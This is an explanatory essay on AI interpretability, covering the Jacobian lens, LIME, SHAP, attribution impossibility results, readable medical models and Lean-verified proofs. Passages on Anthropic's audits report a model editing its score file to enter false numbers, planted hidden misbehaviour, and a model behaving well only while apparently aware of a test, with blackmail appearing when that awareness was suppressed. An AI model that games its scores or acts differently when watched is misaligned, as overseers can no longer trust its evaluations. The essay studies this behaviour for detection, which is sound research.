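Large language models have far more parameters than the chess networks, and most of their tasks have no single correct answer to look for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used circuit tracing, a method that maps how features influence one another on the way to a particular answer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) mention in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the researchers found a language model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had actually got the result. People therefore can't rely on the model's own explanation, a problem that also affects written reasoning traces.

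The work they were commenting on introduced another method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the final layer, at that point in the text and later. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

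Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text. Multiplying a new set of activations by $J_\ell$, then applying the model's usual final step, gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for this kind of table of effects. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activations they can express as a combination of a few of these words, usually no more than 25.

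Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the lens partway through the calculation, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This shows that the pattern affected the answer, which the word list alone could not show.

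The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote in Spanish. So the lens can reveal a step in Claude's reasoning but doesn't show how Claude keeps writing in the right language.

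These findings don't show that researchers can now explain 10% of Claude's behaviour, because a pattern with little variance can decide an answer, as "spider" did, and reading a pattern doesn't explain how the model produced it. To say what share of behaviour is still unexplained, researchers would need a way to count behaviours and a standard for when they had explained one. The unexplained part clearly includes most of the processing behind ordinary fluent writing.

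The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, which is a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Anthropic says that nobody knows what determines which concepts enter the J-space.

### Does the explanation have to be complete?

Some researchers aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, while others think partial results are a better goal. The argument for completeness is that the parts left unexplained could still affect the output. In Leela, changing one number out of about 1.5 million could greatly alter the choice of move. If Lucie's bank wants to guarantee that her Twitter follows never affect her score, it has to account for every route through which they could, not just find one part of the network that ignores them.

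The case against seeking a complete explanation is partly about the work involved. Finding out how a tiny network does modular addition took careful work, and a change in training settings can produce a different mechanism. Companies also replace large language models often, so a complete explanation might be out of date before anyone finished it. Partial methods have already produced useful results. Anthropic used the lens when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file containing its score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model entered the false numbers.

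A partial method can therefore find a fault but can't prove there are no others. Faults are also easier to find when researchers already know what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. In one test, they counted words from a fixed list, including "fake", "trick" and "secretly". Even on routine coding requests, these words appeared often in the misbehaving models and hardly ever in a normal one. But this test could miss a hidden goal unrelated to the listed words.

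### From researchers to users

Most of these results are useful mainly to people who can run experiments on a model's activations. Anthropic has released code and a public demonstration for models whose weights are available, but a user would still have to work out what the lens's list of words means. For example, when Claude failed to follow an instruction not to think about something, "damn" often appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure, but acknowledge that the word might be a response to the instruction itself. Someone reading the list without that warning could easily conclude that Claude was annoyed.

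The grandmasters could use what Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero because it was turned into puzzles, which chess players already learn from. Lucie would also need any findings from inside SmartCredit put into a form she could use. But if she wants to know what her score would have been without the late payments, the bank can change her file and run SmartCredit again, without looking inside the network. Internal methods are more useful for questions that are hard to answer by changing the input, such as whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an executive and never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

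## Can an explanation be both simple and true?

The full arithmetic behind Lucie's score doesn't help her, but any account short enough to read has to leave something out. Weld and Bansal therefore think that explanations can almost never be both easy to understand and faithful. Researchers still tend to want both. For example, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) defines explainability as providing an explanation that is both accurate and easy to understand.

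Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that a simple model is its own best explanation. For a complex model, they propose treating the explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original. People can then ask how good the approximation is and for which inputs it holds.

### A simple model that holds nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which approximates a model only in the neighbourhood of one input. Suppose a classifier has labelled a message from an online discussion group as being about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME explains the label in five steps:

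1. It lists the words in the message.
2. It makes thousands of copies of the message, each with some words removed at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a weighted sum of a few words to the classifier's outputs, so that errors on close copies count most.

The user sees the few words and their weights. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

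$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the original message, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ records which words the copy still contains. $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights shrink as that distance grows. A copy at distance $\sigma$ counts 37% as much as the original, and a copy twice as far away counts less than 2%. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero up to a fixed number of words and to infinity beyond that. Allowing more words generally makes the explanation more faithful but harder to read, and a person has to choose the limit.

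Even a rough explanation of this kind can expose a serious fault. The classifier in the example classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, then the same predictions with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change.

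### Finding the right words

The students could talk about snow because LIME had shown them regions of the picture. The classifier's raw input was pixels, but knowing that a single pixel raised the score for "wolf" explains little. LIME therefore uses a separate program to divide the picture into patches of similar pixels, and it makes altered copies of the picture with some patches greyed out.

Weld and Bansal object that this program draws the regions without regard to how the classifier decides. If the classifier relies on a texture that runs across the whole picture, no single patch corresponds to it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a rule that patches can't express at all.

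The students also supplied the word "snow". The classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or just a light background at the bottom of the picture, so someone who had learned that it detects snow would probably be surprised when it classified a husky on pale sand as a wolf.

Engineers who have access to the network's internals have better options. Weld and Bansal describe a classifier that researchers trained together with a caption-writing system so that its internal units might match things people can describe. It could then justify the label "Laysan albatross" by mentioning a hooked yellow beak, a white neck and a black back. But some of these explanations include details that aren't in the picture, and some useful features may not have a name.

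### Two true explanations that disagree

Even with clear words and no sampling errors, local explanations can seem to contradict each other. Take a model that multiplies its two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$$

The slope for each input, which is how fast the output rises as that input increases, equals the value of the other input. LIME finds these slopes if it samples evenly around a point.

| Point | Output | Slope for $x_1$ | Slope for $x_2$ | Local explanation |
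|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | $x_1 + 3x_2 - 3$ |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 1 | $3x_1 + x_2 - 3$ |

If these were two bank customers with the same score, the first would hear that $x_2$ matters three times as much as $x_1$, and the second would hear the reverse. Both explanations are correct. Telling everyone that the inputs matter equally would be simpler but wrong for both.

Each explanation also becomes less accurate as the inputs move further from the customer's own. If the first customer's inputs change to (3.1, 1.1), her explanation predicts 3.40 and the model outputs 3.41. At (5, 3), it predicts 11 and the model outputs 15. She can't tell from the formula how far to trust it, although Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating its faithfulness on the sampled copies and showing her the result.

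In this case, the explanation "multiply the two inputs" is both short and exact. The trouble comes from forcing a product into a weighted sum, so the conflict between simplicity and truth depends partly on which forms an explanation may take. Designers build some readable models from terms like this product. A large neural network is unlikely to have such a short formula.

### Sharing out the output

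SHAP, which gave different main reasons when Hwang and colleagues reran it on credit records, deals with a different question. It divides the gap between a model's output and a typical output among the inputs. Suppose the typical case for the multiplying model is (1, 1), with an output of 1, and we want to explain the output of 6 at (3, 2). The gap is 5. Changing $x_1$ first adds 2, and then changing $x_2$ adds 3. In the other order, $x_2$ adds 1 and $x_1$ adds 4. SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two orders, which gives $x_1$ a share of 3 and $x_2$ a share of 2.

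Besides sampling the records they compare with, SHAP programs usually sample the combinations of inputs, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra input and passes a billion at 30 inputs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that sampling also makes LIME's explanations uncertain.

SHAP's main attraction is a theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of dividing the output has three desirable properties, a result that *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also sets out:

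- The shares and the typical output add up to the model's actual output.
- An input that is missing from the case gets no share.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall.

These properties make the division fair, but the shares may not show how the output would change if an input changed. At (3, 1), $x_1$ gets the whole gap of 2 and $x_2$ gets zero, because $x_2$ already has its typical value. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 would still double the output, so a share of zero doesn't mean that an input is unimportant.

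Data scientists often meet conflicts like this. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 nearly always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

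The interviewees mostly ignored differences in the raw scores, which they thought weren't comparable. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, so if two methods each give Lucie five reasons and three are the same, their agreement is 0.6. They applied the measures to six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across many types of model.

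They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

A disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is false. At (3, 1), the slopes rank $x_2$ first and SHAP ranks $x_1$ first. Both calculations are right, but they answer different questions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would spare data scientists from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

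### Explanations that ignore the model

Some explanations barely depend on the model, which is a more basic fault. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes testing for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. If a saliency map stays much the same, it can't be showing anything the network learned. A second test compares the original network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

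According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that were independent of both the model's weights and the training data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, which may look coherent but have nothing to do with the classifier's decision.

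Later work limits this criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, did respond when the weights were randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. Even guided backpropagation passed the check on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

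Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. It shows only that the weights affect the map, and a map that depends on the weights can still misrepresent what they do. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* nevertheless takes its own method's success on the test as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### What an attribution can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem with using SHAP to answer "what if?" questions is general. Suppose two models score people on income alone. Lucie earns £30,000, and the bank explains her score by comparing her with a typical customer who earns £40,000.

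| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (Lucie) | 550 | 550 |
| £33,000 | 565 | 500 |
| £40,000 (typical customer) | 600 | 600 |

SHAP's shares have to add up to the gap between Lucie and the typical customer, so income gets −50 in both models. But a £3,000 pay rise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B, and she can't tell from the −50 which model she is dealing with.

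The theorem covers every attribution method that is "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the scores add up to the gap. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own. Suppose someone uses such a score to judge whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Their chance of being correct for the least favourable rising model and their chance for the least favourable falling model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

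The proof needs two further assumptions. Some of the comparison cases must lie outside the range of changes the person is asking about, as the £40,000 customer does. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough that fixing a model's behaviour near Lucie leaves its behaviour elsewhere free to vary, which is true of most neural networks. Changing the model further from Lucie can then produce any attribution at all, even though its behaviour near her stays the same.

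This result describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each attribution to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the network was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature.

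Several approaches still work despite the theorem. If the model is a weighted sum, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly, and for a tiny enough change the slope gives the right answer for any smooth model. The most general approach, as with Lucie's late payments, is to change the input and run the model again. Broader questions require more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking whether small changes to ten features ever move the output by more than 1% would take roughly 20,000 runs, even assuming a limit on how steep the model can be.

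An explanation of a large model can be both simple and true if it covers very little. "With an income of £33,000 you would have scored 565" is short and exact, but Lucie can't learn from it what she would have scored with £35,000 or how her late payments affected her score. This is why Weld and Bansal want people to be able to ask follow-up questions.

### Does a truer explanation help the user?

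Developers often compare explanation methods by their faithfulness scores, assuming that more faithful explanations give people a better understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying how correct an explanation was while keeping its appearance the same.

Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. Every line contained a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) at a random position, hidden among natural-looking peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured band showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly relied on. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew where the band belonged. They placed it correctly for one group and shifted it for the other three, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part that mattered. Participants practised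 on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the drop from 85% to 70% was also significant. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues found no reduction and could rule out one of 10 percentage points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. These results suggest that below some threshold above 70%, making an explanation worse does no further harm because people are already close to guessing, but they don't show exactly where that threshold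 is.

The averages don't show that the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations were split. Twenty-three of them got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the explanations were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

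A correct explanation may not have been enough partly because it was still incomplete. The band showed participants where to look, but they had to discover for themselves that a peak meant Class A. Some struggled with the format itself, and 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured band when asked what pattern the AI used. Others could predict but couldn't state the rule. Of the 23 accurate predictors in the fully correct group, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a different pattern and 2 reported none.

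The task was artificial, and people who know a subject might notice when an explanation points to the wrong place. Every group also saw some explanation, so the study can't show whether a poor one is worse than none. But participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to whether the explanations were correct. In the group whose explanations were 55% correct, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct ones. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to participants' accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and users of a real system usually can't check whether they are.

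## Is intelligibility worth designing for?

In the mid-1990s, a large medical research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one set of records, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to try on patients, and chose logistic regression.

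*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) illustrates why intelligibility matters with a rule-based model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who badly needed that treatment.

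The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For instance, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. Testing on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed such a fault. The asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk scored better.

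### A model that doctors can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Their version, called GA²M, also has terms for some pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is the extra effect of two features together. Logistic regression has the same form without the pairs, but each curve must be a straight line. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from 66 to 90 and then levels off. The training program fits the single curves first, then searches for pairs that account for the remaining errors. The 46 features form 1,035 possible pairs, but the model uses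 only 10, so a doctor can see the whole model as 56 graphs.

The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, so a patient of that age who is otherwise average has a total of −1.85 and a risk of 13.6%. Suppose the asthma graph subtracts 0.3. An 86-year-old with asthma then has a total of −2.15 and a risk of 10.4%. A doctor who sees that the graph lowers the predicted risk can set it to zero, which returns the patient's risk to 13.6%. The doctor can also redraw it to add 0.3, which raises the risk to 17.5%. Neither change affects the other graphs. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall.

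The model therefore does well on both halves of Weld and Bansal's test, since a doctor can predict the effect of a change and can correct the model. But the correction is partly guesswork. Setting the graph to zero wrongly treats asthma as harmless, and redrawing it requires a number that doctors can't estimate from the records, because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, and training again. The asthma graph would then probably point upwards, if someone had recorded those visits.

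The graphs also exposed unexpected problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients also got help sooner. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120; staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary of this work, suggests that the 1990s networks had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based model hadn't learned them. Training a readable model beside an unreadable one therefore isn't enough, because the two may have different faults.

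A pattern can also be a fault for one purpose and not for another. In a talk on these models, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unedited model suits a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare with the care they normally get. It needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on that care. The asthma graph looks the same in both cases, so the reader has to know some medicine and what the model is for.

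Reading every graph soon becomes impractical. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained individual predictions by showing the six terms that added most to a patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% risk, four of the six counted earlier hospital stays. Such local explanations are helpful, but a dangerous pattern in one of the other 4,450 terms could go unnoticed for years until that term appeared in a patient's top six.

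### Who needs the explanation?

Weld and Bansal give seven reasons for making AI systems intelligible. The pneumonia case illustrates one of them, the danger of misleading features. Both developers and medical experts need an explanation here, since a programmer may not know how dangerous asthma is. Patients gain much less from one. A patient with asthma might find it odd to hear that asthma had lowered her risk, but a hospital shouldn't rely on patients to find errors in its software.

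A system can also pursue the wrong objective. Weld and Bansal borrow Lipton's example of a hiring program that should balance productivity, ethics and legality, although nobody knows how to write that balance as a formula. Tests that use the program's own incomplete formula can't reveal what it leaves out. But once someone suspects a particular omission, testing is usually enough. For example, a hospital worried that its robot blocks stretchers can watch the corridors. Explanations help developers mainly with omissions that nobody has thought of.

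Good testing is most of what developers need when conditions change after training. They can keep comparing predictions with outcomes, which is easy for a spam filter because users complain within minutes. But a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. In the meantime, developers who can read the model can judge which of its patterns should still hold. Using a model can also break a pattern. If hospitals had sent asthmatic patients home because the model rated them low-risk, they would have stopped giving the intensive care that made asthma look safe.

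Giving users control is a better reason to explain a system's behaviour to them. A woman whose news feed fills up with stories about divorce can't easily correct it if she doesn't know whether the cause is a friend's posts or an advertisement she once clicked. But a working "show me less of this" button might serve her just as well as an explanation.

User acceptance is the weakest of the seven reasons. Weld and Bansal cite evidence that people are happier with an algorithm's decisions, and more willing to accept them, when the decisions are explained. But acceptance is only desirable when the decision is right. They also cite the psychologist Koehler, who found that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. A bank could exploit this by giving a false explanation, so experiments on reliance have to check whether people reject wrong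 answers as well as accept right ones.

Scientists who hope to learn from a machine need an explanation more than anyone, since testing shows them only that the machine is right. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero, for example, already knew it played better than they did. The remaining reason to design for intelligibility is the law, which can give someone like Lucie a right to an explanation even if developers have no use for one.

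### What a readable model costs

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that much of this debate depends on the mistaken assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. People who assume this keep the unreadable model and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that the explanation can't be entirely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original model. She proposes that nobody should use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well.

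Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to judge whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret and may use more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a model that has three rules. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Florida, the two are about equally accurate, although both are wrong roughly a third of the time. A defendant can check the three rules against her own record and notice if a clerk has mistyped the number of offences.

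Rudin argues that when the Rashomon set, the set of about equally good models, is large, it probably contains at least one that people can read. This is plausible for most tables of data, but it isn't guaranteed, and finding the readable model can take a lot of computing and expert time.

The results of Caruana and colleagues support her. The table gives the AUC of their models. The last two methods combine so many decision trees that nobody can read the resulting model.

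| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA²M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

GA²M scores highest on one task and 0.0002 below the best model on the other. Replacing straight lines with curves improved accuracy much more than giving up readability did. The comparison leaves out neural networks, but those tested in the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia records, which would put them roughly level with GA²M.

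Two medical datasets are too few to generalise from, but a broader comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. A particular bank or hospital might still lose some accuracy by using an additive model, and would have to measure the loss on its own data.

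Images and text are harder because their raw inputs mean little on their own, so designers have to build readable parts into a network. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues did this for photographs of birds. Their network compares patches of a new picture with patches stored from training pictures, and adds up the similarities. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design. Users can follow the sum but not how the network calculates each similarity, so someone who sees two matching patches may not know whether they match in colour or shape.

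*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar compromise for text. The model stores several sets of numbers for each word, which people can inspect and edit, but an ordinary network determines how much each set counts in a given sentence. It needed 170 million parameters to match a conventional model with 124 million, and both are tiny by current standards. None of today's leading language models is readable in Rudin's sense, but companies have spent vastly more on unreadable models, so this doesn't show how well a readable one would perform at that scale.

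Rudin's proposal is therefore strongest for decisions based on tabular data, like Lucie's. Under it, her bank would have to show that a model with 100,000 inputs, including the fans of French film she follows, predicts repayment better than an additive model with a few dozen.

### Objections and replies

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that asking for explanations can be the wrong priority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories about how treatments worked. On his view, if studies show that a system no one can interpret is more accurate, insisting on one that people can interpret could lead to more deaths.

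But doctors trust aspirin and lithium because researchers tested what happens when patients take them. The pneumonia networks had only predicted outcomes in old records. Testing their advice properly would have meant sending some asthmatic patients home, which no ethics committee should allow. London's argument is convincing for a system that has passed a trial in the setting where doctors will use it. Without such a trial, reading the model is one of the few ways to catch a fault before it hurts someone.

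Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want explanations as a means to something else, such as fairness, and can often pursue that goal directly. For example, a bank can find out whether SmartCredit is unfair to women by comparing the scores and repayments of men and women. This is often quicker and more reliable than inspecting weights, but it finds only the faults that someone has thought to test for, and nobody had thought to test for chest pain. Inspection can miss faults too, because a reader notices only the patterns that strike her as strange, so a bank should use both methods if it can afford to.

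Another objection is that people are opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold machines to a double standard. A judge gives reasons for a sentence, but nobody inspects her brain, and psychologists have good evidence that people often misreport why they did something. Zerilli and colleagues think it should usually be enough for a machine to give the kind of reasons people expect from one another. The objection applies to Lucie because SmartCredit learned from human credit assessors, whose reasons are equally hard to recover.

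This is a good argument against demanding a full account of every weight. It is less persuasive against asking more of machines than of people when doing so takes little effort. Lucie's bank can change one number in her file and score her again, but nobody can make a judge forget a defendant's age and sentence him afresh. A machine's mistakes can also affect more people. An assessor with a strange dislike of freelancers affects only the customers on her desk, but the same quirk in SmartCredit affects every customer of the bank.

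Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, warn that explanations can reassure doctors without good reason. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which region influenced the diagnosis but not what the system found there. A doctor who sees the map over the diseased lung may assume the system noticed what she would have noticed. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend testing systems thoroughly on patients from several hospitals instead of explaining single decisions.

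Rudin makes much the same complaint about post-hoc methods, but she concludes that hospitals should use models that need no separate explanation. The two positions are closer than they look. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods help developers audit a system or look for bugs, which is how Caruana's team used their graphs. Ghassemi's team criticises the use of these methods at the bedside, where a doctor has only a few minutes to interpret a single patient's heat map.

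All of these objections treat explanations as a way to get better decisions, but Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need them to look after their own interests. Lucie needs to know roughly how the bank decides so that she can plan ahead, perhaps by clearing a debt before she applies again. She also needs to know what the bank counted against her so that she can challenge a mistake. Even if the bank's system were perfectly accurate, she couldn't plan ahead without an explanation.

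The lawyers Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that explanations are the right remedy. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they argue that people harmed by a decision mostly want it corrected, and that outside auditors may be better placed to find the problem. Auditors would be better at detecting that SmartCredit marks down a whole neighbourhood. But only Lucie knows that one of the late payments in her file belongs to a former flatmate, and she can't say so unless the bank tells her that late payments counted. Helping applicants plan is harder to defend as a reason for explanations, because if the bank retrains SmartCredit every few months, the advice in one refusal may be out of date by Lucie's next application.

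### Proofs that nobody has read

In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure of a result before anyone understands it. A person or an AI system writes a proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. An AI system that writes a proof has no part in checking it, so the check works even if the system is as opaque as SmartCredit.

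The problem is older than current AI. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with huge computer calculations. According to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express, referees spent years on it and still couldn't certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

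AI has made such cases common. In August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had released solutions to ten long-standing problems, each with Lean code. Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and this code contained no such gaps. A release on 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, then published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results.

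OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises Lean versions of "many" of the proofs, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. The number in its title is lower because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after a sign error was found in one proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Mathematicians can rely on a theorem before they follow its argument if the proof has Lean code. Otherwise, someone has to follow the argument first, and it may be wrong even if the manuscript is fluent.

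When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the code proves the statement written in the code, but a mathematician must still check that this statement is the intended one. The written paper may also differ from the code. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the paper has the same defect as an unfaithful post-hoc explanation, because mathematicians who study it to learn why the verified theorem is true would be studying a different argument.

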